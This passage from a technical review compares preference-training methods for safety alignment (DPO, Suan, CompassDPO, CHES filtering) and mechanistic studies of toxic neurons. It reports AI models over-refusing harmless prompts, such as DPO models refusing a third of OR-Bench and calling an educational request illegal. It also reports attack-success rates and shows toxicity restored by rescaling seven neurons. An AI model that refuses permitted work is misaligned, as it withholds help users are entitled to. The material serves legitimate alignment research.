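Here m is the policy's own log-ratio, the number of nats by which the chosen response leads the rejected one. The reference model doesn't appear in the first part, so the push depends on whether the policy has the pair in the right order. With their setting of τ = 1, the weight is 0.73 when the refusal trails by 2 nats and 0.002 when it leads by 5. In DPO with β = 0.1, the worked pair would still have a weight of 0.18 at a lead of 5 nats. (The paper describes τ as controlling the preference margin, but a positive τ makes the push fade sooner,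 the opposite of SafeDPO's Δ.)

The second part pulls each response separately back towards its reference probability, so Suan, unlike DPO and IPO, penalises a shift that lowers both responses' log-probabilities by the same amount. The pull has a maximum strength, so it can't dominate training.

Together, the two parts give even a single label a finite target. If the two log-probabilities in the worked pair could move freely, the push and pull would balance at β = 0.1 when the refusal is about 2 nats ahead, which makes it about seven times as likely as the instructions. A pair that starts with the refusal 5 nats ahead would barely move.

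The experiments used eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. Each went through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then one pass of preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and HarmBench contains harmful requests. These are averages over the eight models:

| Method | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Attack success, HarmBench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1–5) |
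|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 25.3% | 31.7% | 4.8% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 7.1% | 4.0% | 26.3% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 17.7% | 20.6% | 5.1% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 7.4% | 4.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 |

DPO cut attack success on HarmBench by almost 90%, but the trained models refused about a third of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. One asked for steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO version of Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model refused and called the request illegal, while the Suan version gave a plan that included testing on a virtual machine.

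Suan's attack success rate was higher than DPO's in 31 of 32 comparisons across the four attack benchmarks and eight models, so the attack results don't support its abstract's claim of superior safety. It is more fairly described as giving up some of DPO's protection to avoid most of DPO's over-refusal. Compared with IPO, Suan looks like a real improvement, with similar over-refusal and less than half the attack success rate on HarmBench.

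The baselines may be weaker than they needed to be. Cherednichenko and Klypa used default settings for the other methods but tuned Suan, partly on XSTest and AlpacaEval, which also appear in the final comparison. They trained small adapters, which usually take higher learning rates than full models, but their peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is still high for DPO. SafeDPO reduced Gemma 2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 64% to 33%. A drop that large suggests that the training settings were wrong for SafeDPO, so its low scores may be weak evidence about the method itself.

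They also varied β on Llama 3.1 and measured attack success, over-refusal and helpfulness together. The quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, a value that had worked well for chat with one of the models described earlier. Raising β brought Suan steadily closer to the reference model but had no such predictable effect on DPO or SafeDPO. This supports the view that β does not reliably keep DPO close to the reference model when each pair has a single label, though they kept the learning rate fixed.

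### CompassDPO: distrusting the pairs that disagree

CompassDPO deals with unreliable labels. Liu and colleagues found that, as they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, a small share of the pairs in each batch came to account for much of the gradient. These pairs may be difficult or mislabelled, and CompassDPO limits their influence.

After the first 30% of training, it identifies pairs with a strongly negative reward margin u, where the policy has moved against the label. It mixes the ordinary loss on these pairs with the loss for the opposite label. If w is the share given to the opposite label, the gradient weight drops from σ(−u) to σ(−u) − w. A pair with a margin of −2 normally has a weight of 0.88, and with w = 0.5 it has 0.38. At w = 1, training pushes the policy slightly towards the response labelled as rejected. A cap on the average w in each batch keeps most pairs at full weight.

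CompassDPO also lowers losses in the top 30% of each batch partway towards the cut-off, so these pairs still influence training, but less.

CompassDPO treats a pair that is hard to fit during training as a possible labelling error. HyPO, described earlier, does nearly the opposite, because it follows the label even when the reference model ranks the two responses the other way.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives the average attack success rate over four outside benchmarks and two judge models. Dr.DPO is an existing variant of DPO designed to tolerate bad pairs.

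| Model | SFT | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 52.7% | 41.2% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.3% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 22.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4% | 14.4% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

CompassDPO had the lowest average every time, but Dr.DPO achieved most of the improvement over DPO. The advantage was clearest with corrupted labels. When Liu and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels for Pythia, one judge rated 69% of the DPO model's responses unsafe, compared with 32% for Dr.DPO and 22% for CompassDPO.

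They then tested Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,300 of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. All the aligned models refused heavily. CompassDPO refused fewer of these prompts than Dr.DPO but more than DPO, so some of its extra safety over DPO probably came from refusing more in general. A version that removed the highest losses entirely made the model slightly safer still, but it also increased over-refusal and lowered scores for knowledge and conversation. Liu and colleagues list over-refusal as a problem their method does not target.

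Their win rates need some care for the same reason, since GPT-4.1 mini judged only which response was safer and a flat refusal could win without being useful. CompassDPO's 90% win rate on Qwen 2.5 shows that the trained model's answers were more cautious than the dataset's own safe answers, but not that they were better.

### Reweighting and selecting pairs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for pairs in which one response is much more familiar to the model than the other. They measure this by mutual information, estimated as how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about a response's next tokens. On harmful prompts, safe responses scored higher in two instruction-tuned models, perhaps because cautious answers resemble one another.

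The B-DPO paper splits 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a balanced half and an imbalanced half and runs ordinary DPO on each. The imbalanced half produced larger reward margins but a less safe model. The safety differences were small. Mistral 7B Instruct did 1.28 percentage points better on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, and 4 points better on XSTest when trained on the balanced half. B-DPO reduces the weight of the more familiar response in each pair and increases the weight of the other. The paper reports that this improved safety on StrongReject by 8.01% over the baselines for Qwen 2 7B Instruct.

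Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, keep the DPO loss unchanged and select which preference pairs to train on. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and choose pairs whose differences point in varied directions. Training on 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) from five datasets recovered most of the safety gains of training on all of them. This suggests that much safety data is redundant, perhaps because thousands of pairs train the same refusal. The evaluation used four attack benchmarks, a truthfulness test and a toxicity test, none of which directly measures over-refusal. Training on the selected pairs could therefore make the model as overcautious as training on the full set.

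### Where the comparisons agree

In the Suan and CompassDPO experiments, all twelve models gave fewer harmful answers after DPO on safety pairs than after SFT alone. Both papers also found high over-refusal after DPO. Compared with DPO, CompassDPO gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless prompts, and Suan did the reverse.

The size of these effects is much less certain. In each paper, the researchers tested their own method on open models with at most 12 billion parameters and relied mainly on automated judges, which can disagree widely. On HarmBench, one of the CompassDPO judges rated 87.5% of the untuned Llama 3 8B's responses unsafe, and the other rated 23.5% unsafe. After DPO, the figures were 41% and 28.5%, so DPO made the model much safer according to the first judge and slightly less safe according to the second.

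Results for plain DPO also vary between research groups. Cherednichenko and Klypa report 3.2% attack success on HarmBench after DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same dataset that Liu and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B. The models are closely related, but the two studies used different SFT stages, methods of making pairs, learning rates and judges. These differences may affect the results more than the choice of loss does.

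## Why the probability of a preferred refusal can fall

Suppose training on the worked pair continues until the policy gives the refusal a log-probability of −34 and the compliant answer −40. The refusal started at −30 and the compliant answer at −20, so the refusal has lost 4 nats and the compliant answer 20. The reward margin is 0.1 × 16, or 1.6, and the loss has dropped to 0.184. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, with the refusal about 400 times as likely as the compliant answer. But the model is about 55 times less likely to write this refusal than before training.

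These two exact responses lost only about two billionths of the total probability. The fall still matters because training updates also change the probabilities of similar responses, so most wordings of the refusal could become less likely while vague answers or reworded virus instructions become more likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Other researchers had already seen chosen responses lose probability, and attributed this to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, near-identical responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement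 still happens in a much simpler setting.

### Training on one word

They took statements from a dataset that tests whether a model's answers support the view that the ends justify the means, and prompted models to answer whether they would say each one. Each answer was a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After a short SFT stage on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss never rose.

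| Model | Chosen word, rejected word | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

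The probability that the preferred word lost went to harmless variants of it, such as "yes" in lower case, when the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, but some of it went to words that meant something else when the two had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

This effect was often brief. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the tokens that had gained most, and a lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90. Gemma ended its "No" over "Never" runs with "No" far more likely than at the start, and Llama did the same with "Sure". The experiment shows that a model can move towards the opposite answer while its loss is falling, but not that it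 will stay there. Ordinary DPO makes only one or a few passes over each pair, so a run might end during this early phase.

Removing the SFT stage did not stop the preferred response's probability from falling, although only Gemma then shifted towards words with a different meaning. Replacing DPO with IPO did not reliably stop it either. With IPO, OLMo's probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" and "Sure" became more likely.

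### How the chosen response can lose

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which a change to the parameters raises each of them fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out what one small step does to the chosen response. Expressed in log-probability, their result is

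$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \big( \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \big)$$

where η is the learning rate and u is the reward margin. The first term in the bracket comes from pushing the chosen response up. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it exceeds the first term, the chosen response becomes less likely.

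Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 28 and the overlap g_w · g_l is 8. The log-probability of the refusal then changes in proportion to 4 − 8 = −4, and that of the compliant answer in proportion to 8 − 28 = −20, as in the worked pair. The margin always grows in a small enough step, because the difference between the two changes is proportional to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which can't be negative.

To explain which responses gain probability, Razin and colleagues look at how a model computes the probabilities for its next token. The network converts the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of these two vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

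Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". Whatever the two words have in common cancels in this subtraction. Suppose that the vectors have only two coordinates, one for how strongly a word expresses denial and one for how plain it is:

| Word | Vector | Inner product with "No" minus "Never" | Probability before | Probability after |
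|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, 1), or less denial and more plainness. "Yes" lies further along that direction than "No" does. Adding half of this difference to the hidden embedding raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from about 5 to about 14, which lowers the loss, but both words lose probability, most of it to "Yes".

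The example keeps the words' own vectors fixed. Training changes them too, which raises the chosen word's probability, so whether that probability falls overall depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected word's. The same happens when other likely words are aligned with the difference between the two vectors. In all three models, the part of that difference at right angles to the chosen word's vector was larger than the part along it, so unrelated words can gain a lot of probability.

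### The CHES score

Real responses have many tokens, each with its own hidden embedding. To extend the theory, Razin and colleagues treat these embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, which ignores how a real network computes them. They find that the fall in the chosen response depends mainly on how closely the hidden embeddings of the two responses align. From this they derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

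$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. If H_w is (3, 1) and H_l is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If H_l is (1, −2) instead, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula is the bracket in the equation above with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. The score requires much less computation than the gradients, since it takes only one pass of the model over the data.

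The derivation of the CHES score sets many coefficients to one. Their true values vary, and only about 69% are positive on average, so the score needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from two general preference datasets by CHES and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring group and gained some in the lowest. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings.

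The score depends partly on length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. A one-line refusal paired with a page of virus instructions could therefore score high even though the two have opposite meanings. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version that averages each response's embeddings instead of summing them.

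### Refusal training that reduced refusal

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The training prompts were about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, after 15 were removed and others were held out for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model chose between the two.

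One pass of DPO over these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The loss decreased in both runs. After training, the models complied with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals.

More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so most of the training favoured one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues tested this by training on only the pairs with two refusals, and then on only the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, refusal rates fell about as much as they had with the full dataset. The drop after training on non-refusals gives developers another reason to discard pairs of two unsafe answers, which SafeDPO keeps. Randomly choosing the preferred answer in pairs of the same type made little difference,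 so the reward model's preferences among refusals weren't the cause.

Other pairs in the dataset may have added to the problem. Razin and colleagues prove, for single-token responses, that adding a pair can lower the probability of a chosen response if the same response is the rejected one in the added pair, under a different prompt. Refusals from a single model tend to repeat the same phrases, so the same wording could easily be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

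They compared three ways to avoid the drop:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.
- Keeping every pair and adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- Training on "gold" pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, written by a range of other models and labelled by people, caused no displacement. The chosen refusals became more likely.

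Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals generally had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. A developer with reliable refusal labels could therefore probably get much of the benefit of CHES filtering by removing the same-type pairs, without computing the scores.

The size of the drop probably depends on the training settings. For each model, Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss ended lower than it began. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate in the CompassDPO experiments described earlier. The gold runs used 10⁻⁶, so the lower rate may explain part of their better result. The filtered runs kept the high rate, but they trained on just 5% of the data, about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch. A run on 18 random pairs would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

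These results don't conflict with the Suan and CompassDPO experiments, in which DPO on safety data made all twelve models less harmful. Those models had not already learned to refuse most harmful requests. The Suan data also paired safe responses with unsafe ones, so no pair contained two refusals. Catastrophic displacement seems most likely when a developer samples two answers to each harmful prompt from a model that mostly refuses, then trains the model on those pairs. Razin and colleagues don't claim that it always happens. Iterated DPO can easily create these conditions, because each round starts from a safer model than the last.

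### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes, based on the softmax function. A gradient step that pushes one token down lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those gets the largest increase.

Take four possible next tokens, and suppose that a large step pushes down either the least likely one, D, or the most likely one, A:

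| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, raises A by 17 percentage points, nearly all of which come from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and when the rejected token was unlikely to begin with. Pushing down A has a much milder effect and raises the probability of every other token.

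They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's comparisons or UltraFeedback. During DPO, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses along with rephrased versions of both. All of them became less likely. Rephrased versions of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than those of the rejected one, so the training did spread to other wordings in the intended direction. However, they lost probability faster than the chosen response itself.

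To find out what was gaining probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight passes through the data, the average total rose from −113 to −63, which shows that the model was assigning much more probability to its most likely next token. These tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because each one is predicted from the chosen response's text up to that point. Eight passes is much more training than the single pass in several of the experiments described earlier.

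Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the chosen response up. When both responses are single tokens, the side effects of the two pushes on all other scores cancel exactly. If C is the chosen token and D the rejected one, the same step raises C from 0.09 to 0.42 and lowers A to 0.45. Razin and colleagues prove that, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen token can never become less likely. In longer responses, the pushes apply in different contexts once the two texts diverge, so their side effects need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect becomes more complicated once both pushes are included.

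The theories are compatible if the alignment of embeddings determines whether the chosen response's probability falls, while squeezing moves probability toward responses that were already likely. Jian and colleagues go further and state as a theorem that, when the chosen response's probability falls, probability flows mainly to the most likely response. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since the gains also depend on the direction the embedding moves. Their experiment supports a weaker claim. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and ran DPO with five correct answers as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving the model's most likely answer out of the training data. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the omitted answer.

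In safety training, pushing down a response that the model would rarely write tends to reinforce what it already does by default. If the model usually refuses the virus request, pushing down a rare set of instructions should strengthen the refusals it already favours. If it usually complies, and the rejected instructions come from another source and are unlike anything it would normally write, the same push may strengthen its own version of the instructions. The second case would fit the Brazilian-Portuguese run described earlier, although other explanations fit too.

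*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs a smaller gradient weight, but often not small enough to suppress the downward push on the rejected response. In safety data, an obviously harmful answer may be an easy negative for a model that has already learned to refuse.

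On-policy data has opposite effects in the two theories. Responses that the model wrote itself have relatively high probability, so lowering it causes less squeezing. But two responses from the same model are more likely to resemble each other, which raises the CHES score. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the on-policy pairs caused the damage and the gold pairs from other models did not, so similarity seems to have mattered more there. A developer can reduce both problems by sampling many responses and pairing only those that differ clearly in safety. LLM-jp similarly pairs responses with a large gap in score.

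### Changing the loss

The simplest change is to add an SFT term, which rewards the policy for the probability of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In a small step, the SFT term adds λ‖g_w‖² to the push on the chosen response. With the gradients used above and β = 0.1, DPO at first pushes the refusal down with a strength of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The SFT term pushes it up with a strength of 4λ, so any λ above 0.05 reverses the fall. The best values of λ in Razin and colleagues' safety runs were 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. The term protects the specific refusals chosen in the dataset, but when both responses in a pair are refusals, it doesn't stop DPO from pushing down the rejected one.

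DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when it is needed. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the loss gives extra weight to the chosen response whenever its log-probability is below the starting value. With u for the ordinary reward margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( u - \beta \lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} \right) \right) \right]$$

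In the worked pair, the refusal's log-probability is 4 nats below its starting value. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2, which reduces the margin from 1.6 to −0.4. The loss is then 0.913 instead of 0.184, higher than it was before training. The policy can no longer get a low loss by making both responses less likely. Once the refusal's log-probability returns to its starting value of −30, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's. Suan's separate pull on each response has a similar purpose, but it also resists increases in log-probability.

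Jian and colleagues add a penalty based on the lengths of the gradients, alongside an SFT objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[ \max\big(0,\ \|g_l\| - \|g_w\| \big) \big]$$

The overlap of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. If the length of g_l is at most that of g_w, the overlap is therefore at most ‖g_w‖², and a small step on that pair can't lower the probability of the chosen response. But the same inequality then doesn't guarantee that the probability of the rejected response falls. This trade-off is awkward for safety training because the rejected response is the dangerous one. Jian and colleagues report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation, but those tests don't measure whether the method preserves refusals.

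*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser instead. It attributes the fall in the probability of chosen responses to the downward push on rejected ones, which produces errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation counters this by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon, but Razin and colleagues' proof gives some reason to doubt this.

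Ren and Sutherland keep the DPO loss but change the SFT stage before it. They train on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, the resulting model's answers were slightly worse than the baseline's. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This method is hard to recommend for harmlessness pairs, because it would first train the model to write the virus instructions. If DPO then only made those instructions less likely, the model might be more dangerous than if it had never been trained on them.

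### When the fall does no harm

A fall in the probability of the chosen response is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. For example, the dataset might contain the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with creating malware", while the model comes to prefer "I can't help with that, but I can explain how antivirus software works". The log-probability of the first refusal could fall by 4 nats while the model refuses more often than before. Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many models whose chosen responses probably became less likely.

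The harm from displacement also depends on how many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct solution will mostly go to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO has often lowered scores on math and reasoning tests. Probability can also move from refusal to compliance, as it did in the SORRY-Bench runs, even though a harmful request has many acceptable refusals, which should make displacement safer.

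A developer can't tell these cases apart using the loss or ranking accuracy. A drop in the log-probability of the chosen refusals is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which responses gained probability. The developer has to sample answers to harmful prompts before and after training and count the refusals to find that out.

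## What changes inside the model, and what stays

Counting refusals before and after training shows how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not what produced the change. DPO might have damaged the parts of the network that produce harmful text, or left them intact and changed how often they are active. Researchers have investigated this by comparing models' weights and internal activity before and after DPO. The most detailed comparisons deal with toxic language, which is easier to provoke and score than refusal.

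### Residual streams, neurons and probes

A transformer represents each token as a vector, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then adds a vector that it computes from the stream at that position alone. After the last layer, the stream becomes the hidden embedding described in the previous section.

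An MLP block consists of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, both fixed after training. If x is the residual stream entering the block, the block adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector determines when the neuron responds. The neuron adds its value vector, scaled by the activation m, to the stream. In GPT-2, the function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero.

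Suppose a neuron's key is (1, 1) and the stream is (1.5, 0.5). Their inner product is 2 and the activation is 1.95, so the neuron adds nearly twice its value vector. If earlier layers shift the stream to (0.5, −1), the inner product drops to −0.5 and the activation to −0.15. The neuron's weights have not changed, but it now adds only a small vector in the opposite direction.

A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the final stream, so an active neuron makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Researchers can see roughly what a neuron promotes by listing the tokens whose unembeddings have the largest inner products with its value vector.

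A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For toxicity, it consists of one vector whose inner product with the residual stream is high for toxic text and low for other text. An accurate probe shows that the stream contains information about toxicity, but not that the model uses this information when generating text.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, before and after DPO. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors for those with the highest cosine similarity to the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions).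 The closest value vector promotes swear words. Another near the top promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Each DPO pair started from a Wikipedia sentence. GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuation by always picking the most likely next token. For the rejected one, Lee and colleagues used the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity while it wrote. They made 24,576 pairs, set β to 0.1, and stopped training after about 6,000 pairs, when the validation loss had converged.

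The table shows average toxicity, scored by an automated classifier, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Closest value vector subtracted from the stream | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Probe vector subtracted from the stream | 0.245 | 23.56 |
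| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors scaled up | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer's residual stream, with no training, made the model's text much less toxic. This suggests that the vectors the probe identified affect what the model writes. DPO reduced toxicity further. For example, given the prompt "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word and the DPO model continued with "cow".

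DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter Lee and colleagues compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the neurons those vectors belong to became less active. The residual stream shifted in a consistent direction, away from the regions where these neurons respond, much as in the two-coordinate example. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

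Unexpectedly, most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic neuron examined had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. They still contribute to the offset because most of GPT-2's neurons are inactive on any given token, and an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation. This reverses the sign of the change in its value vector, so the change pushes the residual stream in the direction of the offset. Each push is tiny, but the pushes from the about 78,000 neurons in the preceding layers add up.

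To test this account, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, while perplexity stayed about the same. So DPO had left the means of producing toxic text in the weights, and changing seven neurons could restore the toxicity without retraining.

The experiment doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by weakening the activations of those seven neurons. Ignoring bias terms, multiplying a neuron's key by ten makes any positive activation at least ten times as large. That is far above the neuron's original level, and the same change would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, though Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison. Activations this large in a few neurons could outweigh a reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved elsewhere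 in the network.

The training data may also have made a small change sufficient. The chosen continuations were already what the model tended to write, and the rejected ones were generated by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. A modest shift in the opposite direction was therefore probably enough to separate the two. Training the model to write text unlike its usual output might have changed it more.

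### Patching the neurons one group at a time

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the toxic-neuron explanation directly. Lee co-authored both papers. The team trained GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, on the same 24,576 pairs. All four were pretrained models without chat training.

They mainly used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations with values from another run or another model to see how the output changes. They set a group of neurons in the original model to their average activations in the DPO version, then measured toxicity again. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should make the original model much less toxic.

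The model became only slightly less toxic. Patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A narrower group of neurons, those whose value vectors visibly promote toxic words, accounted for about 20% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the others. The toxic-neuron explanation therefore worked best for GPT-2, the small 2019 model that Lee and colleagues had studied, and even there it left most of the effect unexplained.

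To locate the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity, which is its activation times its value vector, projected onto the probe's direction. After DPO, 52–58% of neurons contributed less and the others contributed more. The drop in toxicity was the total decrease minus the total increase.

They sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, using the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before training:

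| Direction of value vector | Activation before DPO | Change with DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The explanation by Lee and colleagues covers only neurons in the top row. Patching all four groups had a much larger effect. The scores below come from a different toxicity classifier, so the GPT-2 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

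| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 neurons closest to the probe patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Activations edited without training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

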